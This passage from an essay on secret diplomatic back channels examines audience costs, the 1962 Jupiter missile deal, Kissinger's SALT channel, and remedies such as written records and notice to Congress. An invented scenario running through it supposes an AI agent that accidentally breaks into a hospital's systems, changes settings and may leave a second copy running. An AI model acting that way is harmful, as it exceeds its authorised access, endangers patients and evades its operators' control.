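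The example also leaves open whether secrecy serves anybody except the leader. If the fishing ground is worth 4 to the country and the 5 falls on her career alone, secrecy spares the country a bad war. But if voters would be angry because the fishing ground is worth 8 to them and she has undervalued it, secrecy lets her give away something she should have kept. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) models this trade-off with game theory. Negotiators are easier to hold to account when the public can watch them, but they then have a reason to take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty, and talks that could have succeeded may break down. Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should publish their debates, and in the modern dispute over opening meetings of the European Union's Council of Ministers to the public.

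*Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of Council negotiations from 1990 to 2019, argues that as formal meetings become public, negotiators have an incentive to take sensitive subjects to informal venues, and it tests this with data on informal breaks. If that is right, a ban on secrecy tends to lead negotiators to bypass the bureaucracy, since fewer people attend an informal lunch than a formal meeting.

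### Why believe a private message?

Governments have kept making private threats and promises for centuries, although on Fearon's account both should be nearly worthless because breaking them carries so little penalty.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, accepts that private threats are less credible but argues that they can work just as well. In his model, the leader receiving a threat has a domestic audience too. Suppose the leader from the example is now the one being threatened. Her rival demands the fishing ground and threatens the escalation that would make her lose 7. If he demands it publicly, she would lose 9 by giving way, so she refuses even if she is certain he means it. If he demands it privately, she would lose only 4 by giving way, while her expected loss from refusing is 7 multiplied by the chance that he is serious. With these invented numbers, she gives way once she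 puts that chance above four in seven, or about 57 per cent, so a private threat can succeed even if she partly doubts it.

Kurizaki illustrates the logic with the Alaska-Canada border dispute, which an arbitration tribunal settled in 1903. Theodore Roosevelt had privately let the British government know that he was prepared to take the disputed coast by force if the tribunal failed to agree. The British member voted with the Americans. He insisted that he had judged the case on the law and the evidence, which would have been hard to claim if Roosevelt had made the threat publicly.

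Private threats may also be more credible than Fearon's model implies. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat can damage relations well beyond the issue in dispute. The threatened state may start to treat the sender as an enemy and look for other allies. A government that is bluffing has good reason to avoid that risk, so a threat is informative even if voters never hear of it. In Trager's example, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary after Bismarck's warning.

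Yarhi-Milo (2013) argues in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that private promises can be credible for a different reason, which is the risk of exposure. If a leader who faces strong opposition at home secretly reassures an enemy, the enemy can publish the exchange, and domestic opponents can use it against the leader. Only a leader who meant the reassurance would be likely to take that risk, and the enemy can see this. Her cases are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to the Chinese leadership in 1972 and the talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo accord of 1993.

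Kurizaki argues that a leader gains because the secret is safe, while Yarhi-Milo argues that a leader gains credibility because it isn't. Both can be true if the secret is safe from the public as long as the two sides cooperate, but unsafe once one of them cheats. In the example, a leader who broke a secret promise would be exposed and lose 5, so she keeps any promise that she would gain less than 5 by breaking. This works badly if the leader controls her own press, or if publication would embarrass the enemy as much as her.

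There is less evidence that leaders incur audience costs than the size of the literature suggests. Several scholars have looked for these costs in crises since 1945 and found few clear cases. Leaders seldom make threats that unambiguously commit them, and the public often cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader has been consistent. Reiter (2025) argues that states prefer to keep their foreign policies flexible, contrary to the conventional view that they tie their hands to be believed. The scarcity of cases is hard to interpret, though. If leaders avoid irrevocable public threats because they fear having to back down, audience costs could influence their behavior even though few leaders ever incur them.

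Experiments can avoid this problem by using invented crises. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) reports an experiment in which 1,203 American citizens read about a crisis with randomly varied features and judged how ready a state was to fight. Both public and private threats made the state look more resolved, and public threats did so slightly more. This gives Fearon's theory a little support, but the theory seems to need a large difference between the two. The participants were also members of the public reading a short description, not the people who receive threats in a crisis.

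### Eighteen thousand documents on Berlin

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, studied which Soviet signals changed minds in the White House during the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, when Khrushchev twice gave the Western powers an ultimatum over West Berlin. The figures here come from their April 2018 preprint, and some changed before publication.

The researchers collected 3,977 confidential State Department documents, mostly telegrams from Moscow, Bonn and Berlin, that recorded what Soviet officials told Americans privately. For public statements, they used 10,715 broadcasts and press releases translated by an American monitoring service. They used another 3,726 documents from the Eisenhower and Kennedy libraries to study how the White House interpreted Soviet behavior. They split the texts into segments of about 300 words and read a sample of nearly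 two thousand, marking those in which the Soviets expressed, or Americans perceived, a Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They then trained a statistical model on that sample and used it to classify the rest. They also searched newspaper reports for Soviet actions and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, Western military convoys or transports were stopped or detained.

Then they tested, over 300 weeks, whether the White House perceived more Soviet resolve after more signals of each kind. On average, about two and a half White House documents a week showed that officials perceived Soviet resolve. The table gives the percentage by which one additional signal raised that number, counting only statements by senior Soviet officials as signals. The ranges cover versions of the test with and without controls for factors such as American elections.

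| One additional signal | Short-term effect | Long-term effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile action** | 4.5–5.8% | 11.6–14.9% |
| **Private threat** | 2.1–3.3% | 5.4–8.4% |
| **Public threat** | 0.7–1.1% | 1.8–2.8% |

Only the effects of actions and private threats were statistically significant. Public threats ranked last, whereas Fearon's theory would put them at or near the top.

Katagiri and Min's explanation is that public statements are noisy. A government has to address several audiences at once in public, so its statements send mixed signals and foreign readers discount them. The variance in their measure of hostility was about 50% higher for public statements than for private ones. They give an example from October 1973, when the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to warn Moscow against intervening in the war between Israel and its neighbours. Soviet leaders were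 baffled, and many concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The finding that actions outweigh words looks solid. The gap between private and public words is less certain than the table suggests, because the estimates for public threats by senior officials are so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the private one. The comparison also favours private words, because diplomats chose which telegrams were worth sending, while the monitoring service translated the Soviet press in bulk. Restricting the comparison to senior officials reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

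Katagiri and Min's evidence is also limited when applied to accident warnings, because they measured whether private threats were perceived as threats, not whether private reassurances reassured anyone. A suspicious government might well believe a threat more readily than a reassurance.

### Going around the officials

In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev proposed that he and Kennedy write to each other directly. Kennedy agreed on condition that the letters stay "wholly private", and remarked that the two governments already had enough channels for official business. He wanted a place to write without the usual polemics. The letters were secret, and bypassing the bureaucracy also took the exchange away from the people whose job was to write those polemics.

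The most obvious advantage of bypassing the bureaucracy is speed. Officials in several departments normally have to read a message before it goes out, and each of them can ask for changes. On 6 June 1967, a reply took over two hours to produce and five minutes to send over the hotline, so a government in a hurry has far more to gain from requiring fewer approvals than from buying faster equipment.

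Bypassing the bureaucracy also protects the secret, because fewer people know it. Suppose each person who knows about the concession over the fishing ground has a 99 per cent chance of keeping quiet until it no longer matters. If nine people know, the chance of a leak is about 9 per cent. If a hundred know, it is about 63 per cent, which is high enough that the leader would rather escalate. If each person has only a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, she would rather escalate once eighteen people know, which is fewer than are on an ordinary interdepartmental circulation list.

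The more contentious advantage is that officials who don't know about a deal cannot block it. Wanis-St. John lists internal bargaining, the negotiation within one's own side, among the difficulties that secrecy addresses. A defence ministry or an ally with a veto may object to terms that the leader would accept, and may prevent a deal. Officials sometimes object to protect a budget and sometimes because they know something the leader doesn't. A leader who has gone around them will not find out which until later.

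Bypassing the bureaucracy works only if the people still involved can deliver what they offer. Henry Kissinger could run his channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, because he had President Nixon's backing. Dobrynin's most important secret meeting was with President Kennedy's brother Robert, more than six years before that channel opened.

### The Jupiter missiles

On 26 October 1962, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter that asked for little more than a promise not to invade Cuba. The next morning, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which demanded that the United States also remove its fifteen Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The missiles were nuclear-armed, aimed at the Soviet Union and already obsolete. Kennedy told his advisers that most reasonable people would think it a fair trade. Most of them opposed it because the United States would appear to be trading away a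 NATO ally's security under pressure. That afternoon they learned that a Soviet missile had shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed the pilot.

Kennedy's official reply that evening ignored Turkey and accepted the terms of the first letter. But before Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, went to see Dobrynin, the president called a few people into the Oval Office to settle what his brother should tell the ambassador. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that although there could be no public bargain over the Jupiters, Robert Kennedy could tell Dobrynin that the president meant to remove them anyway once the crisis was over. The nine people who knew of this, including the two brothers, agreed to tell nobody else. That excluded Vice President Johnson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the director of the CIA and the Turkish government, which had the missiles on its territory.

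Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at the Justice Department at about a quarter to eight. According to the cable Dobrynin sent to Moscow that night, Kennedy told him that the military was pressing the president to respond to the loss of the aircraft, that a chain reaction might follow, and that Washington needed an answer the next day. He offered the promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey, Kennedy replied that if they were the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. But he said that removing them would take four or five months, because NATO had formally decided to put them there, and that the president could say nothing about it in public. He added that only two or three people in Washington besides himself and his brother knew, though in fact more did.

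Robert Kennedy's own memorandum of the meeting, written three days later, is more guarded. By his account, he told Dobrynin that there could be no deal of this kind, but that he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily in time. The difference mattered a good deal to the Americans, who wanted to be able to deny a trade, but hardly at all to Moscow.

Khrushchev accepted publicly on Sunday without mentioning Turkey. On Monday Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy a private letter from Khrushchev that set out the understanding on the Jupiters. Kennedy returned it the next day. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy confirmed the promise orally but would not keep such a document, because it might surface one day and ruin his political career. This illustrates Yarhi-Milo's mechanism, since a letter in Soviet files with an American reply would have made the promise more secure because it could be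 exposed, and Kennedy refused to supply a reply for the same reason. The Soviets could still have leaked the story, but they would have had only their own word as evidence. The Americans removed the missiles by the end of April 1963, roughly on schedule, and explained that submarines would do the job better.

There are two reasons to doubt that the secret offer ended the crisis, although the numerical example fits that explanation. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali concluded from Soviet records that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before he learned what Robert Kennedy had offered, in which case the offer only made that decision easier. And in 1987 Rusk disclosed that the president had prepared a fallback, in which the secretary-general of the United Nations would propose the trade publicly and Washington would accept. If Rusk's memory was right, President Kennedy might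 have made the trade publicly rather than go to war. His payoffs would then have favoured conceding in both rows of the table, and secrecy would have done more to spare him political damage than to prevent war.

Secrecy also spared Kennedy the political damage of being seen to back down, but it hurt Khrushchev, who could not tell anyone what concession he had obtained. The Chinese leadership accused him of capitulating, and the humiliation over Cuba was among his colleagues' grievances when they removed him in 1964.

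The nine in Washington defended the secret for years. In December 1962, a magazine article by two journalists with good access to the White House quoted an unnamed official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich". Stevenson had recommended, among other things, trading away the missiles in Turkey, which is close to what the president then did. Early in 1963, officials told Congress that there had been no deal. Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, described the conversation about Turkey as a refusal to bargain. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the book and had been in the Oval Office that evening, admitted in 1989 that the diaries it was based on explicitly described a deal and that he had changed this.

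For about twenty years, officials and scholars learned from a version of the crisis in which Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev gave way. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and another of the nine, wrote in 1988 that their silence had misled colleagues, allies and successors into thinking that firmness alone had been enough. Johnson, the first successor, had attended most of the crisis meetings but not the one where the nine agreed to the secret concession. Nobody can show that he would have acted differently over Vietnam if he had known about it. But he and his advisers, several of whom did know, were working in a country that believed its greatest success in a nuclear crisis had required no concession.

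### What an accident warning needs

Kennedy and Khrushchev were bargaining, and they needed a way to exchange what each wanted from the other without being seen. A government that reports an accident isn't bargaining, but giving the other side a fact that it badly needs and will probably discover anyway.

Lasting secrecy would be both useless and harmful in the invented hospital case. The nine could hide the Jupiter promise because few people knew of it and there was nothing to see until engineers removed the missiles. In the hospital case, ambulances have been turned away since three in the morning, so State B's government will have to tell its public something within hours, and other hospitals may need to know which password to change. State B can reasonably keep State A's first call confidential while both sides find out what happened, but if it agreed to a request from State A to hide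 the cause for good, it would be lying to the victims.

Even this short period of confidentiality gives the receiving state the benefit Kurizaki describes. At 08:00, State B's ministers have not yet accused anyone. If they hear privately that the intrusion was an accident, they can decide against retaliation without appearing to lose their nerve, whereas the same decision after a public accusation would look like a retreat.

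Secrecy may not be enough to persuade the sender to call. In the example, a government loses 4 by admitting the fault in private, 9 by admitting it in public, and 7 if it stays silent and the other side retaliates. If it puts the chance of retaliation at one in ten, its expected loss from silence is only 0.7, so it won't use even a secret line. India's leaders may have reasoned along these lines in 2022. To get such a government to call, a channel has to reduce the loss from admitting the fault to below 0.7. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do fairly well at reducing this loss for missile launches, because a duty officer who sends a standard form isn't confessing to anything.

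Private admissions are more credible than private threats in one respect. Admitting that your company's system broke into a hospital is embarrassing, and the victim can publish the admission, so nobody is likely to make it if someone else was responsible. The receiver can therefore mostly believe the claim of responsibility, but can't put as much trust in the claim that the break-in was an accident. A state that had attacked the hospital on purpose, and expected the victim to trace the attack, would also prefer to call it an accident. Only evidence that the victim can check, such as the agent visibly stopping, can distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack.

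Accident warnings need the speed that comes from bypassing the bureaucracy, but back channels usually cut out the people who understand the fault. Robert Kennedy could carry his message alone because it covered only what the president was willing to do. In the hospital case, the engineer could say which settings the agent had changed and whether a second copy was still running, but an envoy could not, even one with the president's full confidence. The engineer would need permission to talk before any incident occurred.

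## What do secret channels cost, and can the cost be limited?

In 1971, Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, spent more than four months secretly working out the outline of an arms deal. Kissinger did not tell Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the arms talks and was the American best placed to answer technical questions. Their channel produced an agreement, but it also had three of the four main drawbacks of secrecy: experts who might have caught a mistake were absent, the two sides came away with different accounts, and Congress and the public could not judge what the government had done. The fourth is deception, which is easier to see in an earlier channel that carried false Soviet assurances to the Kennedy brothers.

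### Two negotiations at once

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. The Soviet Union was quickly building intercontinental missiles, and both countries had plans for anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems to shoot such missiles down. Soviet leaders wanted an agreement on ABM systems alone, which would have left them free to keep building missiles. President Nixon wanted limits on both and saw the American ABM programme as his main bargaining chip. By the end of 1970 the talks had stalled.

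Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, reconstruct what followed, largely from the recordings that Nixon secretly made of his own conversations.

| 1971 | Kissinger and Dobrynin | Smith's delegation |
|---|---|---|
| **9 January** | Kissinger offers an ABM agreement if Moscow stops starting new intercontinental missiles. | Knows nothing of the offer. |
| **10 February** | Dobrynin has confirmed that Moscow agrees in principle. | Still knows nothing. |
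| **15 March** | They make little progress while a party congress occupies the Soviet leaders. | Resumes formal talks in Vienna. |
| **4–9 May** | They are still settling the wording. | Hears a very similar offer from the Soviet negotiator and reports it as new. |
| **19 May** | The text is final. | Smith learns of the channel at breakfast and is to tell his colleagues that evening. |
| **20 May** | Nixon and the Soviet government announce a breakthrough. | Must turn the announcement into a treaty. |

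The two negotiations collided in early May. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, described the offer to Smith over dinner, then talked to him for five hours on a boat trip. Smith naturally thought the Soviets had made a move and wanted to answer it. Kissinger complained to Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, in a phone call whose transcript the U.S. State Department has published, that he couldn't deny the offer was the Soviet position "because no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and was well known for talking at length. Kissinger ended up asking Dobrynin what the two of them should do about the American delegation.

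Kissinger suspected that Moscow was playing one channel against the other. His secrecy made this possible, because Smith would not know if Semenov offered him something Kissinger had already turned down. The secrecy may also have excluded more of the American government than of the Soviet one. Two days later, Dobrynin told Kissinger that the whole Soviet government had worked on each sentence, for the first time in his nine years in the post. Dobrynin may have been flattering Kissinger, but no American department had worked on any of the sentences.

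Smith's note of the breakfast on 19 May is in the *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He told Kissinger that the drafting was imprecise and that critics would object to an announcement that two countries had agreed to agree. He also thought the text weakened the American position by assuming that an ABM agreement would follow. Kissinger promised to try to make one small fix but said he had no room for others. Smith replied that he could take no responsibility for the drafting. Kissinger said he understood, and that he knew who would get the blame if anything went wrong.

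Smith was polite that morning and said that he cared about the product, not the process. Kissinger told Nixon that the reaction was very positive. Smith was angrier in his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980), which describes negotiating "behind the back of all responsible Administration officials save the President". Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* also quotes an October 1971 telephone call in which Smith complained that he looked like a fool in front of Semenov. He had just learned from a news wire that Nixon might negotiate on SALT in Moscow. Another member of the delegation, General Royal Allison, considered the channel dangerous and personally offensive, according to a summary of his interview with the American broadcaster GBH.

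### The missing submarines

The most damaging ambiguity concerned missiles on submarines. A footnote to another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Office of the Historian quotes a draft letter to the Soviet premier that Kissinger showed Dobrynin in February 1971. The letter's clause on offensive weapons would have stopped new construction of "land-based ICBM launchers" and did not mention submarines. A Soviet note, also in the Office of the Historian's records, accepted the idea of freezing "strategic offensive weapons", which could well include submarine missiles. The public announcement of 20 May promised only "certain measures" on offensive weapons. Readers of all three could reasonably have disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could go on building missile submarines.

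Smith wrote in his memoir that he had pointed out this gap. His note of the breakfast doesn't mention submarines, so he may have noticed the gap only later, when he saw the records. Either way, the American delegation soon asked for a limit on submarine missiles, and the Soviets did not think they had agreed to one.

Towards the end of 1971 Dobrynin told Kissinger that the record of their talks before 20 May was unclear, but that he thought of them as mostly about land-based missiles. Kissinger's own *Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the Office of the Historian, records his reply. He argued that the letters legally left the United States free to include submarines, but granted that the conversations had been mainly about land-based missiles. He added that the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not be at all unhappy if the Soviets refused, because they could then start a new submarine programme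 of their own. So he may have left the question of submarines open on purpose, or at least not minded much. If so, his flexibility made things harder for the negotiators who had to settle it.

It took them most of a year. Early in 1972 a Soviet general read out a paper saying that a freeze on land-based missiles alone would be "sufficient". Smith noticed that the Soviets had previously called the inclusion of submarines "inappropriate", and asked Semenov whether the change meant anything. Semenov waited until his interpreter had left and then said in Russian, "You have very good antennae." Smith reported the exchange to Kissinger in a private message, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. A busy White House would probably have missed the change in wording that Smith, a full-time negotiator, noticed. But Smith also kept the episode from his own colleagues, leaving it out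 of his normal reports to avoid raising hopes. The editors at the Office of the Historian describe the exchanges between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication". On 10 April, six weeks before the Moscow summit, Semenov was still calling the American demand "artificial", according to another *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (Smith, 1972).

Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow that month, and the two governments settled on a ceiling of 62 modern Soviet submarines with 950 launchers, but they still disagreed about the old submarines. At the summit in May, they discussed a figure of 740 launchers, above which the Soviets would have to scrap older missiles to add new ones. Kissinger said the figure suited him if it included two old classes of submarine. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Smirnov, a Soviet deputy premier,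 objected that this had not been the question the day before, and Kissinger answered, "It wasn't discussed."

On 25 May, the evening before the signing, Kissinger asked Smith for advice by telephone. Smith was in Helsinki and had not seen the latest exchanges. In *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, Smith (1972) answered that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to give categorical advice. He suggested holding firm, and sketched a compromise that would leave out sixty old launchers on twenty diesel submarines. He then reconsidered and warned in another cable that leaving them out would look like a free ride for the Soviets. Kissinger was furious. The sixty missiles made up less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force, had a range of a few hundred miles, and could be fired only when the submarines surfaced.

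Kissinger seems to have had the stronger argument, even though Smith was the expert. But an expert is unlikely to be at his best when he has to judge a negotiation by telephone, within hours and without its history. Kissinger later attributed Smith's change of mind to frustration at being so far away when the negotiation he had every reason to consider his own was ending.

### Did the channel break the deadlock?

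Kissinger's defence is that nothing else would have worked, because the Pentagon and the arms control agency wanted incompatible things, officials leaked to the press, and Nixon had no patience for clearing every proposal with every department. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger denies that he negotiated without experts. He estimates that at least 90 per cent of the work on SALT went through the regular government process, and says that he used the secret channel only to break deadlocks, with options that officials had already studied. An arms control committee that he chaired met more than fifty times in Nixon's first term. He could also point out that later presidents observed the agreement on offensive weapons even after it had lapsed.

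Raymond Garthoff, who served on Smith's delegation, accepted that the channel produced a new basis for agreement. But he said, in an interview transcript at the National Security Archive, that the delegations could have reached a similar outcome if the White House had authorised them to explore the same ideas. Whether they could have is the main point in dispute. The delegation was stuck partly because Nixon hadn't allowed it to offer what Kissinger was offering. But Nixon could not have changed its instructions without the departments finding out, and they might have fought him for months.

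Even if Kissinger was right to make the first approach in secret, the case for continuing to exclude Smith is much weaker after 10 February, by which time Moscow had agreed in principle. Smith already favoured combining the two kinds of limits. Telling him would have let one more person into the secret and given the text three months of expert attention. Nixon distrusted him and feared that he would take the credit, but neither reason justified excluding him.

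Kissinger's account of misunderstandings is also hard to reconcile with the records. He admits that misunderstanding was a considerable possibility because he and Dobrynin each took their own notes, but claims that "It did not happen". Dobrynin's memoir agrees. Yet in 1971 and 1972 the two men argued about what they had agreed on submarines, and about whether the two agreements had to be negotiated in parallel or one after the other. They may have meant the weaker claim that neither accused the other of lying about what he had said.

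Kissinger also writes that the channel worked best while the departments didn't know it existed. Once they knew he would make the final concessions, they took extreme positions and left him to take the blame for compromising. He concludes that the procedural and human cost was high and that the arrangement was not "a precedent for the future".

Outsiders could not judge any of this. In the spring of 1971 Nixon asked senators to keep funding the ABM programme because it gave him leverage in the talks, but did not tell them what he was offering in return. On 19 May the Senate voted on whether to halve the number of American troops in Europe, and Nixon did not tell senators beforehand about the next day's announcement. Kissinger then briefed reporters without revealing his own part. A CBS correspondent concluded that Smith and Semenov had struck the deal, which upset Nixon because he wanted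 the credit himself and the public heard that it belonged to Smith, whom he had excluded.

### Bolshakov's assurances

Georgi Bolshakov edited a magazine at the Soviet embassy in Washington and was also a Soviet military intelligence officer. An American journalist introduced him to Robert Kennedy, and the two met regularly and informally from May 1961. Kennedy found him useful, and believed that a message sent through him had helped persuade Khrushchev to pull back Soviet tanks facing American ones in Berlin in October 1961.

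A year later Bolshakov returned from a visit home with an assurance from Khrushchev that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. Soviet ships had been unloading nuclear missiles there since September. On 16 October 1962, CIA officials showed the president's advisers photographs of the missile sites. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Thirteen Days* that he realised then that "it had all been lies".

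Bolshakov apparently didn't know that he was passing on a lie. Moscow had not told him or Dobrynin about the missiles. A dishonest government benefits from an honest messenger, because the listener will look for signs of deceit and find none. Kennedy had known Bolshakov for more than a year and had good reason to think him sincere, but Bolshakov's sincerity was no evidence of Khrushchev's.

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, gave President Kennedy much the same assurance in the Oval Office on 18 October, with aides and interpreters present, so the back channel was not solely to blame for the deception. But a foreign ministry's statement goes to specialists whose job is to question it, and they might have asked what exactly Khrushchev meant by "defensive". A message between friends gets less scrutiny and more trust. Washington learned the truth from a reconnaissance aircraft. American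 journalists soon exposed Bolshakov's role, and Moscow called him home.

### General Milley's calls

General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020, four days before the presidential election, and again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the Capitol. The calls went through the Pentagon's ordinary arrangements, so they were not a back channel in the strict sense. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described them in *Peril* in September 2021, and they became a scandal because the public, and by his own account President Trump, had not known about them.

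Critics accused Milley of exceeding his authority. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he was the president's senior military adviser but had no legal command over forces. According to the book, he had promised to warn Li if the United States was going to attack. Trump said this would be treason, and Senator Marco Rubio urged President Biden to dismiss Milley. Christopher Miller, who was acting defence secretary in January 2021, said he had not authorised the call.

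Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee under oath on 28 September that intelligence had shown the Chinese feared an attack. He said he was certain that Trump did not intend one, so his task was to convey that and calm things down. He said he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's office, and that eight people had been on the October call with him and eleven on the January one. He also said that staff had circulated a summary of the January call to other agencies the same day, and that he had told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it himself. The next day, he told a House committee that he would never tip off an enemy about a surprise attack.

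On this evidence, the calls look like normal military diplomacy. Milley's promise to call ahead is more awkward because, taken literally, it committed the United States to something only the president could decide. It may also have been the most reassuring thing he said. The government has not published a full transcript, so outsiders have to choose between the book's wording and Milley's explanation of it.

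Still, senators could question him within two weeks of the first press reports, and he could name the people who had listened. By contrast, Smith's note of his breakfast with Kissinger appeared in the official record in 2010, sixteen years after Smith died. Having staff present protected Milley as well as the public, although not completely. Biden gave him a pre-emptive pardon in January 2025, hours before Trump returned to office, and the new defence secretary ordered an inquiry into his conduct about a week later. After that, a general considering a similar call may decide that silence is safer for his career.

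### Support for a deal nobody saw

Wanis-St. John argues that the secrecy of back channels makes agreements easier to reach but harder to carry out. Leaders considering peace talks don't know whether the enemy is serious, what hardliners on their own side will do, or how much it will hurt them if the talks are exposed and fail. Secrecy reduces these risks for a time by keeping out rivals and opponents, but leaders may need their cooperation later. When those who were excluded learn of the deal, they still have their old objections and also resent how it was made. Leaders who meet this resistance are tempted to hold the next round in secret too, which makes the problem worse.

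His main evidence comes from the Israeli-Palestinian talks of the 1990s. In 1993 a Palestinian delegation was negotiating with Israel in Washington and insisting that it stop expanding its settlements. Meanwhile, officials of the Palestine Liberation Organization were secretly meeting Israelis in Norway, and they signed an accord that did not explicitly require a halt. The head of the Washington delegation, Haidar Abdel-Shafi, became a critic of the accord. The settlements kept growing, which did much to turn Palestinians against the accord. As with the submarines, the channel bypassed negotiators who cared about the issue that later caused trouble. But that cannot fully explain the opposition, because the Palestinian movement Hamas and much of the Israeli right would have opposed almost any deal, however the two sides had reached it.

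The arms talks give the argument weaker support, because the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in August 1972. There was still resentment. Senator Henry Jackson attached a demand that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers, the White House purged the arms control agency to placate its critics, and conservatives came to see SALT as Kissinger's way of conceding Soviet superiority. But the two governments could carry out the treaty largely on their own, whereas Oslo depended on how millions of people behaved.

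An accident warning is more like Oslo in this respect than its small size suggests. It needs no ratification, but it is useful only if hospital administrators, network engineers and police act on it within hours. If ministers keep it secret to protect the channel, the receiving country gains very little.

### Five remedies and what each gives up

An agreed written record would have helped most with the submarines. Kissinger and Dobrynin did exchange letters, so the problem was partly what they left out. In May 1971 Kissinger wanted to strengthen one verb to make clear that the two agreements would come at the same time. Dobrynin said that going back to Moscow would take another two weeks, so they settled for an oral note. Even the text that both governments had approved appeared in Moscow with "treaty" where the English had "agreement". Agreeing on a record takes time and forces negotiators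 to face differences they might prefer to leave vague. The record can also leak, which is why Robert Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter on the Jupiter missiles. These objections are much weaker for an accident notice, because the sender isn't asking for a concession and both sides benefit from having the affected machines and the time of the event in writing.

Technical staff on the call can catch errors in time to correct them. The Israelis brought a lawyer, Joel Singer, into the Oslo talks in June 1993, and his long list of questions showed how much the draft left unsettled. It also alarmed the Palestinians, who thought Israel was reopening the deal. Adding people also raises the risk of leaks, and a specialist who answers freely may reveal how his country detects intrusions. A workable compromise is to let specialists draft and check the technical part of a message while the leaders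 keep anything political to themselves. The specialists need to be involved from the beginning, as Smith's telephone consultation in May 1972 shows.

Promptly notifying a few legislators with security clearance gives someone outside the executive a chance to object. American law on covert action offers a model, since it lets the president limit notice to eight leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees. But the recipients can do little with what they learn. After a briefing on secret surveillance in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor an attorney. Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. An administration can still say afterwards that Congress knew. Notice also needs a fixed deadline. The Reagan administration was required to report its secret arms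 sales to Iran "in a timely fashion", but it had said nothing for almost ten months when the press found out. Requiring notice within 48 hours of sending a message would prevent such delays without letting legislators veto an urgent warning, though it would increase the number of people who might leak.

The Case-Zablocki Act covers agreements, not individual messages. Congress passed it in 1972, after senators discovered secret military commitments in Asia, and it required the government to send Congress the text of any non-treaty international agreement within sixty days. Governments can avoid such a rule by making their arrangements non-binding, as most understandings about crisis communication are. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 therefore extended the law to non-binding instruments that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect American foreign policy, and to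 others that senior members of the foreign affairs committees request in writing. The State Department must now send Congress the texts every month and publish the unclassified ones within 120 days.

The amended act has a large gap for crisis channels. It excludes non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so it probably wouldn't cover a memorandum between two militaries on how to telephone each other. The act also refers to instruments, which most naturally means documents, so it would be hard to apply to an unwritten understanding between two leaders. Extending the act to military arrangements would close the larger gap, but other governments may not want Congress to have their texts, which would give them a reason to put less in writing.

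Publication after a fixed delay serves historians and later officials better than it serves voters. In 2007 the American and Russian governments jointly published both sides' records of the Kissinger-Dobrynin meetings, according to the National Security Archive. Readers can now see where the two men's reports of the same conversation differ. But publication took more than thirty-five years, longer than the thirty that American law allows for the State Department's documentary series, and by then officials had long since drawn their lessons from incomplete accounts.

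People who know their words will be published in a few years may write more guardedly or not at all. This is a reason to set different publication delays for different material. A threat between leaders may stay sensitive for decades, but the technical facts of an accident are often harmless within months, once engineers have fixed the fault, and other possible victims need them even sooner. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how long to keep a software flaw confidential.

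### Public rules and private messages

The Washington-Moscow hotline shows that a government can publish almost everything about a channel except its messages. The 1963 memorandum listed the cable route and the number of teleprinters, yet Johnson and Kosygin still exchanged confidential messages over the line in 1967. Legislators and allies knew that the line existed, where its terminals were and what the two governments had promised to do with it.

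A channel for reporting incidents can work without being kept secret from the rest of the government. Kissinger's channel worked less well once officials knew about it, because they hardened their positions and left the concessions to him, but that matters only in a negotiation. An official who reports a malfunction has no concession to save for later, so the duty officers at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers lose nothing when other departments know what they do.

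Public rules will not stop leaders from bargaining in secret, and sometimes leaders should. The hotline had been in service for more than seven years when Kissinger made his offer to Dobrynin, and he still used a private channel. But the rules can at least keep warnings out of private channels, so that a report of an accident doesn't depend on whether two particular people are on good terms or in the same city.

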